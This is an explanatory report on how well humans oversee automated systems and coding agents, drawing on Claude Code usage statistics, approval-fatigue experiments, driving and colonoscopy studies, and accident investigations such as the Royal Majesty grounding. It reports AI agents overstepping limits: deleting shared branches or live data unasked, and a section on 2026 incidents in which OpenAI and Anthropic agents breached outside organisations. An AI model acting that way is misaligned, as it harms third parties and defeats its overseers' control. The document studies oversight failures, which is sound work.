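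Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).

The people with 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. If half of new users chose automatic approval in 40% of their sessions and the other half never did, the average would be 20%. If the second half then stopped using the product, the average would rise to 40% even though no one had changed how they work.

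To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find out which turns contained errors. The invented figures below are for 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain an error the user should stop.

| | New user | Experienced user who watches | Experienced user who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interrupted turns that contained an error | 20 | 40 | 10 |
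| Detection rate | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Anthropic's figures correspond only to the first row. Data on when users interrupt would also help, since a user who is watching should stop the agent soon after a wrong step. A larger sample would not be enough by itself. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but they came from about 235,000 people, and fewer than two sessions per person on average is too few to show how most individuals change.

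The logs contain little evidence about long tasks, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes by early January 2026. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People therefore seem to be less involved in the tasks where errors can accumulate most.

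An agent can partly make up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it has drawn a wrong conclusion early on and treats it as settled.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. One possible reason for such high rates is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another.

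A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and 20 more are harmless but unwanted. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does a careless user who rejects 30 at random and stops, on average, 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones.

An experiment described in the August post gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

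Claude Code users reject about 3% of requests in ordinary use. If the testers rejected ordinary requests at the same rate, they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command late in a session than any other. However, unless the researchers chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic used the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

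The fall within a session could have two causes. Tired people may read less carefully, and people who have seen 50 harmless requests may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. A break would help with tiredness but wouldn't change that expectation. Mitchell and colleagues add that the user of an agent has to get her own work done while overseeing the agent. Every request interrupts that work.

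According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users had not turned off.

Even a user who reads every request may not have enough information to judge it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server when she may have meant only those on her own machine. The command is normal, so to judge it she has to compare it with what she meant several steps earlier.

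Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, a much higher rate than for individual requests. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent intends to do and why. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she found an error. Still, the rate suggests that people who approve individual requests with little scrutiny still use some judgement.

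### What developers say they check

Interviews help explain why plans get more attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They rarely watched an agent while it ran. They put their effort into setting limits and drafting a plan with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards.

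During the review, several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One read the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong and ignored the agent's intermediate steps. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows the plan and the plan settles every important choice. Another developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it and decided differently in another part hours later. If the plan had left that decision open, both parts could have matched it.

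The developers also took code to be correct if it passed its tests, although several said this depended on how good the tests were. An agent that misunderstands the task can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests if it writes both.

Some developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as with an ensemble of world models.

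Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite field observations and a survey by Huang and others suggesting that experienced developers seldom accept an agent's first attempt and keep steering and editing its work. Adjusting scrutiny to the stakes is sensible, and Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

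Careful review takes a lot of time. The developers found code they had not written harder to understand, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. A reviewer who sends 500 lines back three times, and rereads all of them each time, reads 2,000 lines in total.

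The interviews also cast some doubt on Anthropic's reading of the logs. The developers noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time or a conversation with too many turns. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent would start doing things they had not asked for. Such signs would not reveal an agent that finished on time with a wrong result. And if a developer stops an agent because it has been running for too long, the log records an interruption by an experienced user, even if nobody was following the work.

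Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. They were also describing their own habits, and such accounts can be unreliable, as with the pilots who falsely remembered signs of an engine fire.

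### Drivers over weeks of use

Cameras in cars can record what supervisors do, so researchers do not have to rely on drivers' own accounts. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT followed 20 volunteers for four weeks of everyday driving. Some drove a Volvo with level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise throughout. After a month, drivers using this system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or looking at a phone.

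A 2019 study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared drivers who owned cars with similar systems with drivers who had borrowed such cars for four weeks. The owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when the systems were on as when they were off, but the borrowers showed no such increase. This fits the idea that attention declines with familiarity, but how quickly it declines is unclear, since the drivers in the first study changed within a month.

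Drivers also choose when to turn the automation on. If they use it mainly on quiet motorways, where they would check their phones more anyway, some of the difference comes from the road rather than the automation. Drivers can glance at a phone without missing a hazard, or watch the road and still fail to respond to one, as in the collisions on Volvo's test track. These studies are good evidence that drivers pay less attention as they get used to a system, but they cannot show how many of its errors drivers would catch.

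### Keeping the skill to check

A supervisor who checks a system's work must still be able to recognise an error. Bainbridge predicted that this ability would fade with disuse, and researchers can test this in colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for growths with a camera, sometimes with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may find fewer growths without them.

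The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They used records from four centres in Poland to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

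The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The mix would have to change a lot to explain the whole drop. For example, if doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk ones, the share of high-risk patients would have to fall from 54% to 30%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

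A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

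| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the margin of error is wide, and the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

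Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of searching less rather than lost a skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. Even if such a habit is reversible, it matters for a supervisor who works with automation every day, because she never goes without it long enough for the habit to fade.

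The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. It did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, which a less thorough search might be most likely to miss. The inexperienced doctors gained practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and was based on existing records.

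A randomised trial of programmers avoids many of these problems, although it tests whether people acquire a skill rather than whether they lose one. Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them knew. Only one of the two groups had an AI assistant, which could write the code on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

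The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. Because there were so few participants, this 17-point gap has a margin of error of about ±13 points. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested the skill a supervisor needs most, finding and explaining errors in code. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance.

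The assistant harmed some participants' learning more than others'. Participants who left the writing or debugging to it scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or about concepts scored 65% or more. The groups had two to seven members, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

The quiz came shortly after a 35-minute task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last. It also did not test whether people could catch an agent's mistakes. But it supports the concern that people who delegate from the start may never learn to recognise a wrong result.

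### From approvals to a detection rate

Logs contain a supervisor's decisions but seldom show whether the action she approved was wrong, so they do not give a detection rate.

In its August post, Anthropic used a model to grade how much harm agents had done in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. Manual approval therefore does not reliably prevent serious harm. But the figure leaves out harmful actions that users refused, so it does not give the detection rate. With 63 harmful actions carried out, for example, the detection rate would be 37% if users had stopped another 37, and 91% if they had stopped another 630. The 6.3% also applies only to flagged sessions and depends on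 a model's judgement of harm.

Slow errors are even harder to count, because the log may show only a series of reasonable-looking approvals. The developer may discover the fault weeks later and repair it by hand, and nothing will connect the repair to the step where the error began. Someone would have to trace the repair back to the session that caused the error in order to count it.

Unexamined approvals can also affect the agents. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which this training reinforces poor oversight. If a developer treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well, a user who approves a plausible mistake without checking it helps train the next version to repeat it.

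## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators, unlike researchers who study usage logs, start from a known failure and work back to the checks that should have caught it. The clearest case they have documented of a slowly growing prediction error is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See gave as an example of misuse.

### How the *Royal Majesty* drifted off course

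The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left St. George's, Bermuda, at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, for a voyage to Boston of about 41 hours. Three officers took turns on the bridge, and the captain visited or telephoned several times in each watch. An autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error behind the grounding to a loose cable.

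Fifty-two minutes after departure, the cable separated from the GPS antenna. The signal came back briefly at 13:09, but within three minutes the receiver lost it for good and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates each new position from the previous one and the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning is a rollout of a very simple model. The model left out the effects of wind and sea, so each step added a small error in much the same direction.

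The wind blew from the east-northeast and carried the ship slowly west. At 22:25 on 10 June, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The position error had grown for about 33½ hours at an average of half a nautical mile an hour, reaching roughly 3% of the distance sailed. In the earlier bound on compounding error, this is the mild case K = 1, in which errors add up but do not magnify one another.

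The map on the bridge looked normal throughout. The autopilot treated the receiver's estimate as a satellite position and steered to keep that estimate on the programmed line. The master later testified that the displays had shown the ship within 200 metres of its track, but the ship had actually been about 16 miles away from it.

### Why the alarms stayed silent

The autopilot compared its own dead-reckoned position with the receiver's and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed while the ship drifted. At the average rate of drift, a comparison with the ship's true position would have set off the alarm after about 13 minutes. An ensemble of world models trained on similar data can fail in the same way, with the models agreeing on a wrong prediction.

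The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any device using the data would check for it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without a signal to send blank fields or an unchanging position. The industry's data standard did not specify how to indicate dead reckoning. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark, and that a systematic analysis of possible failures would probably have revealed the problem.

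The crew's only warning was a one-second chirp from the receiver, followed by the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. A depth alarm could have alerted the officers perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, as it would be in a harbour, instead of the usual three metres.

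Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and this system had done so on earlier voyages. When the GPS signal was poor, the map jumped and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers knew how to handle these failures, but they may have learned from them that a steady map and a silent alarm meant a good signal.

### The checks that the officers missed

In the open ocean, the officers could find the error only from their instruments, which included a working receiver for Loran-C, an older navigation system that used radio stations on land. Evidence from outside the ship appeared in the last four hours. The table lists the main opportunities to find the error.

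| Time | What could have exposed the error | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:30 | The navigator compared GPS with Loran-C | They agreed within about a mile; the cable failed some 20 minutes later |
| Every hour | Officers plotted the ship's position on a chart | They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver and overlooked "SOL" and "DR" |
| 10 June, 17:00 and 18:00 | The chief officer said he compared GPS with Loran-C | He reported a difference of only about a mile |
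| 18:45–19:20 | The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes was due | The chief officer took another buoy for it on radar, and glare hid it from view |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer, now on watch, took no action |
| About 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at the ship's true position | Nobody is known to have answered; the call was not urgent |
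| By 21:45 | The next buoy did not appear | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer took no action |

The chief officer's mistake about the first buoy was understandable. He found a radar target at the time, bearing and distance he expected, which suggested that the ship was on course. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck about 15 miles west-southwest of the buoy he was looking for. By that evening the ship had drifted about 15 miles in roughly the same direction, so the wrong buoy appeared almost exactly where the right one should have been. He could have caught the mistake by identifying the buoy by eye, but he thought the displays made that unnecessary.

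His account of the Loran-C comparison is harder to accept. If the ship drifted steadily, the positions from the two systems should have been about 14 miles apart at 17:00, but he remembered a difference of one mile. Fishing crews saw a cruise ship about 16 miles west of the traffic lanes at 20:42, which fits a steady drift. The NTSB found no sign that Loran-C was faulty and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking. The chief officer may have glanced at the second receiver without comparing the numbers, or he may have sincerely remembered a check he never made, like the pilots with the false fire warning.

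The officers and the master checked the ship's position often, but most of their checks used the same source. The marks on the chart, the map on the radar screen and the master's inspections of both all depended on the GPS receiver. Five independent checks that each have a 50% chance of exposing an error will all miss it only about 3% of the time. If all five repeat one faulty reading, the fifth is no more likely to expose the error than the first. Majesty Cruise Line told its officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not require them to compare two instruments.

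The master's questions about the buoys should have provided an independent check, but it failed because the second officer based his answers on the display. He later testified that he had reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

The error was easy to find on a radar set to a longer range. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using the other radar at a range of six miles. The master ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

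Investigators offered several reasons why nobody had noticed the error sooner. The GPS had been reliable for about three years, so the officers may have thought they did not need a second source. The map was detailed and convincing, and the officers had become passive monitors of it. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, mostly in normal conditions, and had probably seen few malfunctions. A single accident cannot show how much each factor mattered, but this one shows that trained supervisors can overlook a large, steadily growing error for more than a day while checking the position every hour.

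### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

The US Army's Patriot air defence system gave its crews far less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

In the Tornado case, the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the aircraft matched them as it began its descent. Its friend-or-foe transponder, which should have identified it automatically, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

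The British inquiry found good reasons why the Patriot crew did not wait. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. They also had no codes for one of the friend-or-foe signals that all coalition aircraft used.

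Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how a precaution contributed to the second shooting. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the missile launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then caused the system to produce a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. He had forgotten or did not know that the units below him were in automatic mode, in which the same order also allowed the launchers to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

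The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two shootings of coalition aircraft therefore amount to about one for every 20,500 flights, but they also make up two of the 11 targets engaged, or 18%. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the 18% figure, because it concerns tracks that the system has already labelled as threats.

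Training made this harder to judge. According to a 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. He writes that the military's requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having someone at the console, and that a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice.

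### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

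A camera filmed the operator, so her missed check is unusually well documented. She spent long periods looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. At 45 mph, the car covered about 113 metres in the 5.6 seconds between the sensors first detecting the pedestrian and the impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop, so the operator could have stopped in time even if she had noticed the pedestrian well after the sensors did. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

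Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber's software would not apply emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, and left that to the operator. The company had gone from two operators in each car to one, and it did little to check whether that person was watching. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. Most were minor collisions, but they gave the company reason to expect that operators would have to intervene.

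Unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s error, this one lasted only seconds. The operator's loss of attention developed more slowly, and nobody at Uber corrected it during the 19 minutes of automated driving before the crash.

### Autopilot and remote assistance

In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of crashes that occurred while Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, was in use. The agency had enough detail on 109 crashes into something ahead to judge what the driver could have seen. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten.

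In these crashes, the system failed to avoid something in its path, and the driver braked or steered too late or not at all. The agency attributed part of the problem to the design, because it judged that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. The agency then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because more crashes had followed it.

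Those figures cover only crashes. The agency had no count of drivers who braked in time, so the figures cannot show that drivers miss about half of the hazards they have five seconds to see. Controlled driving tests are better suited to measuring how often drivers miss such hazards.

Robotaxis have no driver to watch the road. Remote supervisors help when the car requests guidance or stops, so they depend on the car to detect that something is wrong and on the pictures it sends.

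An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how an autonomous system can misread an event and how the people overseeing it can initially lack the evidence to correct it. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then misread the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. No remote worker could have intervened in those few seconds. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, an early video that the car sent to Cruise's staff showed the collision but not the dragging.

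### How long operators took to notice unauthorised agents

In 2026, several AI laboratories reported that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. These incidents give some idea of how long an organisation can take to discover what its agents have done. They provide little evidence about whether people would notice a plan that slowly goes wrong, because they involved unauthorised action rather than drifting prediction.

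The best-documented case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

It is less clear how long detection took at Anthropic. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these evaluations took place at least three months before the disclosure, but staff may have noticed the breaches well before the company made them public, so this gap is only an upper limit on the time to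 detection.

### Missing successes, hindsight and blame

None of these investigations can show how often people detect failures, because they leave out the failures that people caught in time. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew had dealt with GPS failures before, but those episodes are on record only because the ship later ran aground.

Knowing the outcome also makes the clues look more obvious than they were. The table above lists eight missed opportunities together, with the explanation for each, but the officers encountered them one at a time over a day and a half, among routine reports, and some were misleading. The NTSB allowed for this when it judged the second officer's failure to respond to the fishing boat's radio call reasonable, since the call lacked urgency and came amid a conversation in Portuguese.

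An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 shooting because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias and argued that the Patriot crews in both the F-18 and Tornado shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. By contrast, the US investigation of the Tornado shooting found no negligence by the crew, and the military disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

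Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a more general pattern, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The last human in the chain is the easiest to blame, because there is usually some action they could have taken.

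The Tempe case partly fits this description. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that a loss of vigilance was inevitable because the vehicle had already completed the test route 72 times. Like Dekker and Hollnagel, he also argues that the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault inside the operator's head.

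The video shows where the operator looked, so the finding that she was not watching does not depend on inferring inattention from the crash. One case cannot show that her inattention was inevitable. That would require records of how other operators behaved after as many laps. But Uber could foresee that some operators would stop paying attention, and it controlled the length of the shifts, the number of people in the car and the emergency brakes.

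In the *Royal Majesty* case, the NTSB spread responsibility more widely. Its statement of probable cause covers the officers' over-reliance, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on several warnings. The second officer bore some responsibility, since he gave the master a false report. Majesty Cruise Line released him after the accident, but a replacement on the same bridge would have had the same one-second chirp as a warning.

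## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Without better training or equipment, another second officer on the *Royal Majesty* would probably have made the same mistakes. Researchers have tested both remedies, along with changes to how and when people see a machine's advice. A good remedy helps people catch more errors without making them reject much more good advice or slowing the work so much that employers abandon it.

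### Training with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared two ways of teaching operators about a system's failures. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

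Participants who had experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others. The training seems to have taught them about the function that failed without making them more careful in general. A delivery operator who has trained with missing barrier alerts might therefore watch the camera feed more closely but still approve a route with a wrong arrival time. To prepare her for slow errors, the training would have to include some, and a trainer would have to show her afterwards where each began.

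An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect on commission errors. Suppose 6 of 12 people without the training accept a wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of 12 with it. The training would have halved the errors, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether they had already seen it fail once. Failures affected participants more strongly than good performance did, so experiencing one failure in training might outweigh many uneventful hours. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training may still reduce it, but a company that relies on training alone should expect some errors.

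Specific warnings may work better than general ones. In one experiment with an AI-supported dashboard, people verified more when told about possible system errors, but not when reminded of their responsibility.

### Accountability and a second person

The dashboard result fits the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, in a thesis, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and Shah and Bliss (2017) as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation.

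The results may differ because people concentrate on what they will have to answer for. The operator has a reason to approve routes quickly if the delivery company asks her to explain every idle robot, but a reason to check them if it asks her to explain every flawed route she approved. Even then, she could justify her approvals by repeating the planner's reasons, as many analysts did with the coding agent's arguments.

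A second reviewer should help if the two people work independently. If each catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64%. But if having a partner makes each of them relax and catch only 20%, together they catch 36%, less than the 40% one person would catch alone. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no significant difference.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a second reviewer for consequential actions. They also propose that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. This would remove one incentive to approve, but two independent reviewers can still make the same mistake if both rely on the planner's forecast.

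### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a finding by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that asking people to decide before they see an AI system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A person who has already decided can compare the machine's advice with their own decision. Researchers call measures like this, which make people think at the moment of decision, *cognitive forcing functions*.

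This fits the time-pressure experiments, in which advice offset some of the harm from hurrying, but only when people had made their own assessment first. Making an assessment first gives only partial protection, though. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had stated a preference still usually switched when the agent argued for the other option.

Deciding first also takes effort, and people may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues point to early evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to reduce over-reliance. A company that judges its software by user satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that reduces over-reliance the most.

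The delivery operator cannot plan an hour-long route in her head, but she could first try to answer a narrower question, such as when the robot will reach the market square and how busy the square will be. If she doesn't know, she can look it up before she sees a confident forecast.

She could save time by making her own estimate only for long routes. In the earlier fleet example, the 100 routes include 90 short ones, which together contain 0.9 errors on average, and 10 long ones, which together contain 2. At two minutes per route, estimating all of them would take 200 minutes. Estimating only the long ones would take 20 minutes and still cover 69% of the errors.

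### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations can increase over-reliance, because people may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the advice is right. According to Liu and Gao, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task alone.

The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, p × d × L > c, shows why. Suppose 1% of routes are flawed, a check finds 80% of the flaws, and a missed flaw causes a loss of 1,000. A check is then worth 8. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 20, the operator should skip it. If an explanation reduces that effort to 5, she should check. But an explanation can also lower her estimate of the error rate without good reason. If it persuades her that only 0.4% of routes are flawed, a check will seem worth 3.2, and she will skip it even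 though it now takes less effort.

For example, "the square will be quiet" gives her a reason but no easy way to test it. "Arrival 9:40; stalls open 9:30" lets her see at a glance that the stalls will already be open, although the arrival time comes from the planner and may be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better explanations and records would solve the oversight problem. They agree that both would help, but reply that users rarely study every detail and that explanations can be wrong. An interface also can't reduce a workload that leaves users no time to read the explanations and records.

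### Displays of a planner's reasons

In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants chose between two unmanned vehicles using displays that should have made checking easier. Both displays showed the computer's final score for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The more detailed one also showed which hazards the computer had counted and how much each had changed the score, so a participant could spot a hazard that was on the map but missing from the calculation.

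| Result | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good advice and correctly judged the information behind it | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rejected wrong advice from the 90%-reliable computer | 67% | 65% |

The extra detail helped people use good advice without increasing their workload. With less detail, participants made worse use of good advice from a 65% reliable computer than from a 90% reliable one. This difference largely disappeared with more detail.

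It did not help people reject wrong advice from the more reliable computer. Participants chose between only two vehicles, so a person who ignored the advice and guessed would have rejected about half of the wrong recommendations. Participants did only moderately better.

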